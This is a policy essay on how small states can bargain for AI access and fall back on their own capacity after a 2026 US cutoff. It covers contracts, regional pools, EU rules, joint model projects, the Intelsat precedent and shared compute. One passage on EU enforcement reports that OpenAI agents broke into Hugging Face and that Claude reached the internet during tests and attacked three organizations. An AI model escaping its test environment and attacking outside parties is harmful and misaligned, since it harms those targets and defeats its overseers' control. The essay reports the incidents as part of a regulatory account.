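Most projects that governments call sovereign depend on foreign companies. When CNAS first published its index of these projects in April 2026, about 70% had a foreign partner. By August the figure had fallen to 63%, because about half of the projects added since January disclosed no foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner include an American company, so American companies are involved in roughly half of all the projects. These figures probably understate the dependence, since a project without a foreign partner can still run on Nvidia chips.

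The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending, and countries outside the top ten rarely report more than a few hundred million dollars. The capacity to run the most important services at home would therefore cost about as much as many governments already spend, though their money goes to many other things.

The "sovereign" products that Stanford HAI examined, from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, often leave customers dependent on the seller in a new way. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep the encryption keys to their data outside its cloud. This helps against surveillance because Microsoft cannot read the data, but customers still lose the service if Microsoft has to stop providing it. A government can also gain more control over daily operations by having a local company run the cloud, but the technology remains foreign.

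Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. This gives Estonia some protection but doesn't cover Uruguay. The promise would not have restored access to Fable 5 in either country. The order applied to Anthropic, so the large cloud platforms could no longer offer the model and their customers lost access too.

### Contract terms that hold up

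A supplier's promise gives no protection against a government order that makes keeping the promise illegal. The terms that still work are those the customer can use without receiving the forbidden service. The table applies this test to the June 2026 order, based on what the order covered, because governments and suppliers seldom publish the terms they negotiate.

| Contract term | Would it have helped in June 2026? |
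|---|---|
| Uninterrupted service | No. Anthropic could not legally supply the models without a license. |
| Months of notice before a suspension | No. Anthropic itself had 90 minutes. |
| Duty to challenge the order in court | Probably not. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, before a typical case would end. |
| A copy of the model's weights held by a third party | No. Handing them to a foreign government would also have needed a license. |
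| Use of the supplier's other models on the same terms | Yes. Anthropic's older models stayed available. |
| Regular copies of the customer's data, instructions and test results | Yes. The customer would already have had them. |
| No payment during a suspension, and freedom to leave | Yes. Neither requires access to the model. |

Contract terms that don't protect a state against a government order can still be useful in other cases. Advance notice helps when a company retires a model for commercial reasons, which happens far more often than a government cutoff. A third party could also hold a copy of a small firm's software and release it if the firm went bankrupt, as GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* proposes for small island states. Frontier developers are unlikely to agree to this, because model weights are their most valuable asset.

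Buying from several suppliers, even if all were American, would have protected a small state in June, because the order named only Anthropic's two newest models. An order covering every American developer would cut off a state that bought only from American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model, ideally run domestically. They point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

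Leicht distinguishes three risks that call for different remedies. If a supplier raises prices, the customer needs software that works with other models. If a supplier runs short of chips and slows its service, the customer needs capacity from companies in several places. A complete cutoff is the most expensive risk to guard against, and Leicht would use domestic infrastructure to protect only security-critical uses. Leicht also proposes national agreements that exchange compute for access. These suit countries with large data centers to offer, while any ministry with competent programmers can build software that switches between models.

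### Buying with a small procurement office

Most small states have few people available to negotiate these terms. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) worked with eleven countries and territories on how their governments use AI. Its *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026) found that many of the most important decisions about AI happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, or in informal choices by civil servants without clear guidance. A ministry can therefore become dependent on a supplier without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an update to office software may add an AI assistant, and a year later the staff may be unable to work without it.

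Officials in Trinidad and Tobago, which has about 1.5 million people, told UNDP that procurement lets them set expectations for vendors without waiting for a new law. But several institutions there share responsibility for AI, which makes coordination difficult. If each ministry writes its own contract, the government may not know how many of its services depend on one model. A list of those services would take little work to compile, and the government needs it before it can decide what the domestic fallback should run.

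GovInsider describes the contracts of small island states as too small to give their regulators real leverage. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) adds that these countries have few vendors to choose from, which weakens their threat to buy elsewhere. They may still get the terms that would have helped in June, which cost a supplier little. Getting a large company to accept penalties or promise to go to court would be harder, but those terms would have done little for them anyway.

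## Can small states gain more by bargaining together?

Some of the world's smallest countries already buy medicines together. A group of eastern Caribbean islands, with well under a million people between them, has bought them for its public hospitals through a joint agency since the 1980s. A survey of 20 common drugs in 2001 and 2002 found that the agency's prices were 44% lower than those its members paid when buying alone. The members promise to buy these drugs only through the agency, so a supplier cannot win over one island with a private discount.

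### Why pools form and why they break up

A supplier that would not assign a lawyer for a week to negotiate with a country of three million people might do so for a group of thirty million. Pooling can also stop governments from undercutting each other. Suppose two neighbors both want the 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example, and each would charge an electricity levy of 2 cents a kilowatt-hour, worth $17.5 million a year. If they compete, the operator can play one against the other and push the levy close to zero. If both hold out for 2 cents, each has an even chance of getting the project, worth an average of $8.75 million a year. But if one quietly offers 1.9 cents while the other holds out, it gets the project for certain and collects $16.6 million a year.

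Cheating therefore gains a government about $7.9 million a year. If the pact then collapses and the levy on the next project falls to nothing, the cheat loses the $8.75 million a year it would have received from each later project, so the pact holds only if both governments think another project is very likely. In a pact of ten countries, each member expects $1.75 million a year from each later project and would gain $14.9 million a year by cheating, so the governments would have to expect eight or nine more projects. A larger group can offer a supplier more, but each member also has more to gain by breaking the pact.

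The other side can also reward a member for leaving. Chile broke with its Andean partners in the 1970s because it could attract investors with looser terms. One strategy Chatham House describes for middle powers is to commit fully to one superpower, without seeking alliances with other middle powers, in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. Every state that does this makes the group less useful to the rest. A small state needs only a small reward to leave, though the group also loses little when it goes.

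Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, hopes that small coalitions of countries with different specialties can use them to bargain collectively. One of Liu's examples is the optical parts for advanced AI chips, for which a French company makes the base material, an Israeli company the wafers, and a Swedish and an American company the lasers. Countries that supply different parts have less reason to undercut each other. But the suppliers are private companies that would have to lose sales whenever the coalition wanted to make a threat, and the American one is subject to US law.

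### Votes in international bodies

The Forum of Small States has 108 members, more than half of the United Nations. It is an informal group whose ambassadors compare notes and support each other's candidates, and it does not negotiate as a bloc. In 2022 it added a digital group, which Singapore also convenes. Through that group, Singapore and Rwanda published an AI Playbook for Small States in September 2024. (Rwanda has about 14 million people, more than the usual cutoff, but a small economy.)

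*Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the playbook as a collection of good practices. It covers training, data and regulation, with examples such as AI-assisted farming in Mauritius and disease surveillance in Rwanda. An official in a small ministry can save months by reading what others have tried. But the playbook created no rules or budget, and suppliers' terms stayed the same.

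Small states have had more formal influence at the UN. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on a General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly government dialogue on how to govern it. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia became the dialogue's co-chairs. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

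The panel writes reports and the dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, so neither can bind a developer or an export agency. The resolution changed only the UN's own rules. A supplier whose home government voted no also has little reason to heed a majority of 117. The UN's plans for AI funding depend on donors, whom the Assembly cannot compel to pay.

A single vote can be worth money when it is scarce and a large state cares about it. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average when it takes one of the Council's rotating seats. This evidence supports individual deals more than joint ones, because the aid went to the country in the seat, not to its region.

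Small states can also seek influence by helping to negotiate treaties. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights body, helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five of them were Latin American, including Costa Rica and Uruguay, and none was African. The convention mainly governs how public authorities in the countries that join it use AI, so it gave Costa Rica and Uruguay no leverage over AI suppliers.

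### Belonging to a large market

Fifteen of the European Union's 27 members have fewer than 10 million people. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales. If Estonia alone passed such a law, a developer could stop serving Estonia and lose little revenue, but leaving the EU's market of 450 million people would cost it far more.

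No other country without a frontier developer seems to have managed this. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only 22% of the provisions they found were binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

EU membership also deals with the problem of cheating. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so Malta does not need its own enforcement team and cannot offer a developer a private exemption in return for an office. Its authorities can still ask the Commission to act. Small members also have some influence over the rules. Most EU laws need the votes of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the population. The 15 small members have only about 14% of the population, so they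 need several large members to pass a law. But if all 15 voted against a law, only 12 governments would be left to support it, and it would fail.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

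By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after it gained these powers, it had not fined a frontier developer or restricted a model.

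That is not long for a regulator, and the companies did at least have to answer. The Act's scope is a more serious limit, because it deals with safety and transparency. The Commission can take a model off the European market but cannot make anyone supply one. The Act therefore gave it no way to counter the June cutoff, and if it barred a model, Estonian ministries would lose access too. Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as the leading skeptic, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity.

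Uruguay and Singapore cannot join the EU, but they might still benefit from its rules. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. One view is that other countries gain little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If the second view is right, Uruguay gets the safer model without regulating developers itself, though it has no say in what counts as safe.

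### Building a frontier model together

Regulating a model still leaves a country dependent on whoever makes it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin School, proposes that countries other than the United States and China train their own model together and run it separately. The paper projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. It warns that these projections are unreliable, and it sets no total budget.

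Members would share a few core facilities. Governments would oversee the project, but its managers would make the daily decisions, to avoid the slow decision-making by consensus that has held back other joint ventures. The paper does not specify how members would vote. Its model for sharing the benefits is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay according to their national income. Members of the project could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion.

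CERN is a favorable precedent for small states. Each member has one vote in its council, and CERN publishes its results, so sharing them with a small member takes nothing from a large one. Sharing an AI model is different because every answer uses chips that another member might want.

In *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the June cutoff, Leicht (2026) estimates the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

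| Item | Estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips in secure data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing capacity until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid connections | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's cost estimate is much higher than the blueprint's figures imply, mainly because those figures each cover a single training run or cluster. Leicht also counts the cost of the experiments behind each run and of the AI agents that now do much of a developer's work, but admits that the chip estimates could be far off.

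The project would operate like a private company under a small group of founders, and each government would appoint a senior politician to deal with it. Members would commit most of their money in advance, and any member that left would lose what it had committed. The likely core is the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, though Leicht doubts they would reliably join. Leicht expects the project to have a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centers opening, and a frontier model about two years after the launch.

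The plan describes Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand as "the usual tag-alongs of Western alignment". Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access "one rung below" the members but would not get full voting rights. Suppose a country of three million people outside the EU contributes 0.5%, or $2.5 billion over four years. That is $625 million a year, about 1% of a national income of $60 billion. In return, it gets lower priority than the members and little say in who is served when chips run short. If access were proportional to contributions, as in the blueprint, 0.5% would roughly match the country's needs, because its population is about 0.6% of that of the EU, Canada and Australia combined.

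The same $2.5 billion would buy about 29,000 chips at the Abu Dhabi campus's expected cost, or pay for more than 80 years of the domestic fallback described earlier, at $30 million a year. Buying into the project makes sense only for a government that expects open-weight models to stop being good enough. The contribution might earn a return, since the treasuries would own the company, but a small shareholder could not sell early.

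On December 2, 2026, seven EU countries and the Commission launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, a joint laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private money. Finland and Luxembourg are among the initiators, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), so two small states have a founding role, which Leicht's outside funders would not have. The laboratory is a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Its initial funding is just over €1 billion, less than 1/400 of Leicht's budget, and it should start work in the second quarter of 2027, Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports.

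### Intelsat

A joint project could also include the country that has the technology. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada was in favor, but nothing binding followed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* has a more detailed plan, in which nine founding countries fund all frontier training and ban it elsewhere. Countries would get votes according to their investment, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. New Zealand is the only small state among the founders. Other countries "in good standing" would receive some equity, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

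The closest precedent is Intelsat, which eleven governments founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. The technology was almost entirely American, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system. Each member had a quota based on its expected traffic, which set its share of the costs and its votes. Comsat had 61%, while Denmark and Norway had 0.4% each. A seat on the governing committee required 1.5%, which Denmark, Norway and Sweden reached exactly by combining their quotas. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% together, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6%. But on important matters, Comsat needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes.

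Intelsat's founding agreement was temporary, and European governments disliked that one company, Comsat, was both majority owner and manager. The members negotiated a permanent agreement between 1969 and 1971, and it took effect in 1973. It based each member's share on how much that member used the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%, and no member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. Five small members from the same region could claim a joint seat on the board, whatever their shares. A separate assembly gave each government one vote, but it dealt mostly with general policy. By the end of the 1970s, an international staff had taken over management from Comsat.

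Small members gained most from the rules on service. Intelsat had to offer access to all parts of the world without discrimination and charge everyone the same rate for the same type of service, so a circuit to a remote island cost no more than one between New York and London. Members could also lease capacity for their own use, and Norway leased some to connect its North Sea oil platforms.

Norway, with 0.4% of the votes, could not have forced any of this through. The United States needed partners because foreign telephone authorities controlled the ground stations at the other end of its satellite calls. It also wanted a single Western system in place before the Soviet Union could offer its own. An American AI developer can answer a question from Oslo without a Norwegian partner, so small states would have less to bargain with in a US-led AI project than they had in Intelsat.

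American control of the rockets also limited what members could do outside Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie satellites, Washington agreed only on the condition that the two countries not use the satellites commercially. That helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided to allow private American competitors to Intelsat, putting pressure on its uniform prices. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001, after the small members' terms had lasted for almost thirty years.

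### Late, and still on American chips

A joint frontier model may come too late. Brookings points out that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, which no coalition of middle powers can match. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, the cost had reached about $600 billion by December 2026, and a 0.5% share of it had risen to $3 billion. The blueprint also relied on five European "gigafactories" having more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the EU did not open bidding for seven gigafactories until July 2026, with €10 billion in public money. At 100,000 chips each, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan.

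Abecassis and colleagues reply that a project does not have to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with much less. They also say that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work for American companies. Chinese developers such as Moonshot are better evidence, because they have stayed within months of the frontier. But developers need to see the leading models to stay close behind them, and Leicht argues that this gets harder as American companies keep their best models to themselves.

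The project would also run on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in its notes. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government that cut off a model for security reasons would sell three million chips to foreigners who want to build an equivalent. The proposed remedy is for the coalition to threaten to stop selling the lithography machines and materials that American chipmakers need if Washington stops the chips, with the expectation that Nvidia would then lobby Washington to settle. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, proposing that these countries turn to China if the United States denies them adequate access.

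Washington could retaliate in other areas, and Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. Among the small members, Estonia, Latvia and Finland border Russia and would lose more from a break with Washington than Portugal would, so they might be the first to want to withdraw. A chip embargo would at least work slowly. Ariane shows that an embargo can push its targets to build their own supply, though advanced chips would probably take longer to replace than rockets.

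Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen and that anything smaller is not worth doing as protection against a cutoff. guywj, responding in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Other proposals are more modest. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers should compete on how well they adopt frontier AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that they jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive rather than win the race.

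For a country of three million, a shared open model is the most attractive of these ideas because it would improve the country's fallback whether or not the country paid for it. But larger countries would also benefit without paying, so they can wait for someone else to fund it. A small state can help run a shared model, though its money would not decide whether one gets built. Taylor and Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, describe how computing centers and cloud companies in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway and Australia share the work of serving Apertus, the Swiss open model, to users around the world. Four of those five countries have fewer than 10 million people.

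## Would shared compute or guaranteed access change small states' position?

The countries that serve Apertus mostly use computers they already own. Several larger plans would give countries a share of machines they can't afford alone, or a guarantee that foreign suppliers will not cut them off. Such a plan strengthens a small state's bargaining position only if it improves the state's fallback. A donated chip in a national data center improves it, but free credits with an American cloud company would stop working in an American cutoff.

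### The United Nations fund

In September 2024 an advisory body of 32 experts recommended two new institutions to the UN. According to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*, a capacity development network would give researchers around the world computing resources and data, and a global fund would invest in compute and models. The General Assembly created neither at the time, but it asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity.

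The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1–3 billion from governments and philanthropies. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess proposals. The fund would first help countries with almost no AI capacity, many of them small island states, acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and compute over two to four years.

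For countries at this stage, the report suggests supplementing a little local compute with cloud services. The local compute would give them more to fall back on, but most of the cloud services would probably come from the suppliers they already depend on. The report also warns that donors often announce money for AI without saying where it will come from. For example, an African summit proposed a $60 billion fund in 2025. Even if that fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

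In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that "our target is $3 billion" for the fund, according to UN India. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister was still backing a "proposed" fund. Two years after the experts' recommendations, the UN had a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but no fund. The United States is unlikely to pay for one. Its science adviser told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

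### What earlier funds raised

The UN tried something similar in 1979. At a conference in Vienna on science and technology for development, poorer countries asked for a fund of $2 billion by 1985. Governments settled on an interim fund with a target of $250 million for 1980 and 1981, about $1 billion in today's money. Donors gave roughly $40 million, or 16% of the target. Rich governments preferred to spend their aid through their own agencies, and they disagreed with the recipients over who should control the money. A permanent financing system replaced the interim fund in 1982 but never raised money on the planned scale, and by the end of the decade only a small trust fund was left.

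President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed the Digital Solidarity Fund at a UN summit in 2003, and it opened in Geneva in 2005. Public bodies that joined would require the winning supplier of any computer or telecom contract to pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund, which would have raised $1 billion a year on $100 billion of contracts. But few public bodies adopted this requirement, and the fund raised only a few million euros before closing after about five years. Most rich governments had opposed creating a new fund, and it was unclear whether procurement law allowed the requirement.

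One of the UN's ideas for paying for the AI fund has the same weakness. Large technology platforms would donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions. The UN report cites the success of Unitaid, a health agency that has received over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But France and other governments made airlines collect that charge, while the technology platforms would be free to stop donating.

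Vaccine bonds are a better precedent. Some donors to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so Gavi has the money immediately. A compute fund needs long-term, binding pledges even more, because chips need replacing after about five years and a single round of donations would leave recipients with outdated machines.

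*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine global funds and recommends that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors renew their money every three to five years, and that a fund keep a year's spending in reserve. The paper presents these as hypotheses because nobody has yet tested them on AI. The voting cap would protect small recipients from a dominant donor, but a government that pays half the cost may not accept a fifth of the votes.

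### What the money would buy

If donors met the same share of the AI fund's $3 billion target as they did after Vienna, it would raise about $480 million. Clusters of 100,000 AI chips have cost about $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 a chip. The table shows what different sums would buy at those prices if the fund spent everything on chips and divided them equally among the 108 members of the Forum of Small States. The smallest sum is what Canada and Britain had committed to a shared compute network by June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025).

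| Money | Chips | Chips per member |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 200–330 | 2–3 |
| $500 million | 10,000–17,000 | 90–150 |
| $3 billion | 60,000–100,000 | 560–930 |

With 90 to 150 chips, a state could run one or two copies of a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 chips. That would cover a few essential services during a cutoff. But the prices behind this estimate are on the low side for 2026. At the Abu Dhabi campus's cost of $86,000 a chip, including buildings, $500 million would buy about 5,800 chips, or 54 for each state, which is too few for K3. Newer chips do more work each, so a smaller model would still run well on them.

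Training Apertus, however, took about 8.8 million chip-hours by its developers' estimate (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). A state with 90 to 150 chips would need seven to eleven years to repeat that training. If the states kept all their chips in one place, they could do it in three to five weeks.

Even the whole pool could not train a frontier model. It would equal 5–8% of the 200,000 chips that the AI company xAI had at its Memphis site by early 2025. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $500 million, so the fund could have paid for one such run and nothing else. American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, a hundred times the UN's full target.

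Estimated demand for compute in poorer countries can be small. At the New Delhi summit, Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan company Qhala, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million chip-hours a year and has about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). About 285 chips running continuously would supply the full amount, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $7.5 million a year. The estimate probably covers what researchers and start-ups could use now, and would be much higher if every African tax office relied on AI. But it suggests that modest donations could help research a lot, though they would do little for bargaining power.

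An equal share of a $500 million fund is worth $4.6 million per state. A country of three million with a national income of $60 billion could pay that itself, but it would be a large sum for a poor island state. Either would have more trouble finding people to run the machines, since testing models and training staff costs far more each year than buying the chips. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, a foundation that pays for public AI resources, warned the same meeting about "white elephant" data centers that nobody has the data or skills to use. A fund might therefore help small states more by employing a shared team of engineers to maintain models for all of them.

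### Pools that already run

India treats compute as a public utility and has gathered more than 38,000 chips to supply it. Private data center companies own most of the chips, and the government subsidizes the rent for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies, which pay about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour. The same number of chips per person would give a country of three million about 80. A small state could copy the subsidy, which needs little capital, but it may have no domestic companies to rent from, in which case the subsidy would go to a foreign cloud firm.

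At the summit, India also proposed Maitri, a platform for countries to share access to compute, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the official who led the working group behind it, called it a "non-binding, voluntary, modular approach" that each country can adapt. India has not promised other countries any of its 38,000 chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that earlier cooperation among developing countries had uneven results and often depended on sustained financing, which Maitri does not yet have. The platform could still save a small ministry work by supplying software and data in a common format.

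Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the summit that delays of 50–100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays matter for tasks that need an instant response, but a tax office that already waits several seconds for a model to read a document would not notice them. A more serious obstacle is that many governments require certain data to stay in the country. Seow also suggested that buyers could combine their demand to get lower prices from cloud firms.

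Europe has shared machines for longer. Its EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body run by the EU and participating countries, pools public supercomputers and has offered some of their capacity for AI training since 2024, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them, LUMI in Finland, has nearly 12,000 AI chips, about as many as $500 million would buy. EuroHPC paid half the cost and allocates half the computing time. Eleven countries, including Estonia, Iceland and Norway, paid the rest and divide the other half of the time according to what they contributed. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, thus has a guaranteed share of a machine it could not have built alone.

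Shared supercomputers are mainly for research, however. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that EuroHPC gives research projects free access, on condition that they publish their results. Researchers apply for time and wait their turn, which suits a university training a language model but not a ministry that has just lost its supplier and needs chips immediately and continuously. A pool could reserve chips for emergencies, but it would have to either leave them idle the rest of the time or interrupt other users when an emergency came. If a cutoff hit all the members at once, the reserve would have to be large enough for all of them.

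Small states can also help provide shared compute. Swiss institutions helped set up the International Computation and AI Network, which offers researchers in poorer countries time on European supercomputers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the network, EuroHPC and an American program among the models for a wider system, and recommends that such facilities have an explicit mandate to serve developing countries.

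Members of a pool also need to agree in advance how to share it. At a Duke University conference summarized in *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), speakers called for rules on membership, contributions, allocation and disputes, and warned that otherwise the largest contributors could dictate who gets the machines. LUMI's formula settles some of this, but it ties a country's share to how much it contributes. The UN's fund would give priority to need, which is better for poor states but gives donors less reason to pay.

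### Promises of access

The G20, the group of large economies, has shown little interest in sharing compute. In September 2025 the United States rejected a declaration on the digital economy that other members had negotiated, so the meeting produced only a chair's statement, according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025). On September 2, 2026, under US chairmanship, G20 ministers adopted the G20 (2026) AI Prosperity Objectives, which are voluntary and mostly concern skills and training. The objectives "affirm the value" of investing in computing resources but do not commit members to providing chips or access.

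Three weeks later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The initiative's earlier *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) aimed both to transfer technology and to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. If shared compute also had to prevent that spread, it would come with rules on use, and someone would have the power to refuse users. Any G20 plan would also need the support of an American government that has just shown its preferences. No country with fewer than ten million people is itself a member of the G20, although the EU and the African Union represent many of them there.

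*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper from the G7's think-tank group by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, asks for much more. It calls on the G7 to give "enforceable guarantees" of access to compute, data, models and platforms, including binding access rights and continuity clauses, which oblige a supplier to keep a service going through a disruption. It also proposes a shared cluster for public-interest research, and common purchasing rules that would let customers move their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. It does not name a budget, an owner for the cluster or a body to enforce the guarantees.

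The main difficulty with guaranteed access is enforcement. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and the Commerce Department forbade it, so a guarantee from the company would not have helped. The guarantee would have to bind the American government. Trade agreements generally let governments ignore their obligations for national security, and Washington would surely insist on that exception, since security was its reason for the June order. It might offer a treaty with the exception included. That would protect a small state from cutoffs over price or commercial disputes, but not from a security order like the one in June.

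A narrower promise might be easier to get. Washington could agree not to withdraw models that have been on sale for a year, except in a declared emergency. Open-weight models would usually have caught up by then, so withdrawing an older model would do little for security. This promise would not have covered Fable 5, which was three days old, but ministries build their services on models they have used for some time. If Washington gave the promise to every country, small states would get the same protection as large ones without bargaining.

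At the UN in September, Pakistan's foreign minister supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI, as long as this does not become "a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix). Rules that delay the release of dangerous models could also determine which countries get them first. A guarantee of access would then have to specify whether a small state's hospitals and cyber defenders count as trusted users, and who decides.

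### Who can stop the service

Estonia has a different kind of guarantee. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential government data on servers in Luxembourg. Luxembourg treats the servers much like an embassy, which its authorities may not enter. In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, Li and Mueller suggest extending such "digital embassies" from storing data to running AI, but they also warn that shared infrastructure can create new forms of lock-in. A state should therefore settle in advance what happens if the host invokes emergency powers, who can physically reach the machines, and how it can leave.

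The table compares the arrangements on the same points.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who allocates time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund (proposed) | Voluntary donors | Recipients, or cloud firms | Recipients, within approved projects | Donors by not renewing, cloud firms and their governments |
| India's public pool | Indian government and users | Mostly private companies | Indian government | Indian government |
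| Maitri (proposed) | Each country | Each country | Each country | Whichever country lends its machines |
| LUMI | EU and 11 countries | EuroHPC | EuroHPC and the 11 countries | EuroHPC, or Finland as host |
| G7 guarantees (proposed) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Suppliers' governments, unless the guarantee binds them |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia | Estonia | Estonia | Luxembourg, by breaking an agreement |

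Estonia's arrangement is the most useful as a fallback, because Estonia controls the machines and Luxembourg, the host, has promised not to touch them. Adding 64 chips and an open-weight model would give Estonia a working AI service that neither Washington nor an American developer could switch off remotely. Washington could still block sales of replacement chips, as it could if the chips were in Tallinn. But a copy abroad would survive a war or a power failure at home, which matters to a country that borders Russia. Estonia and Luxembourg are both small, so neither has much to gain from threatening the other.

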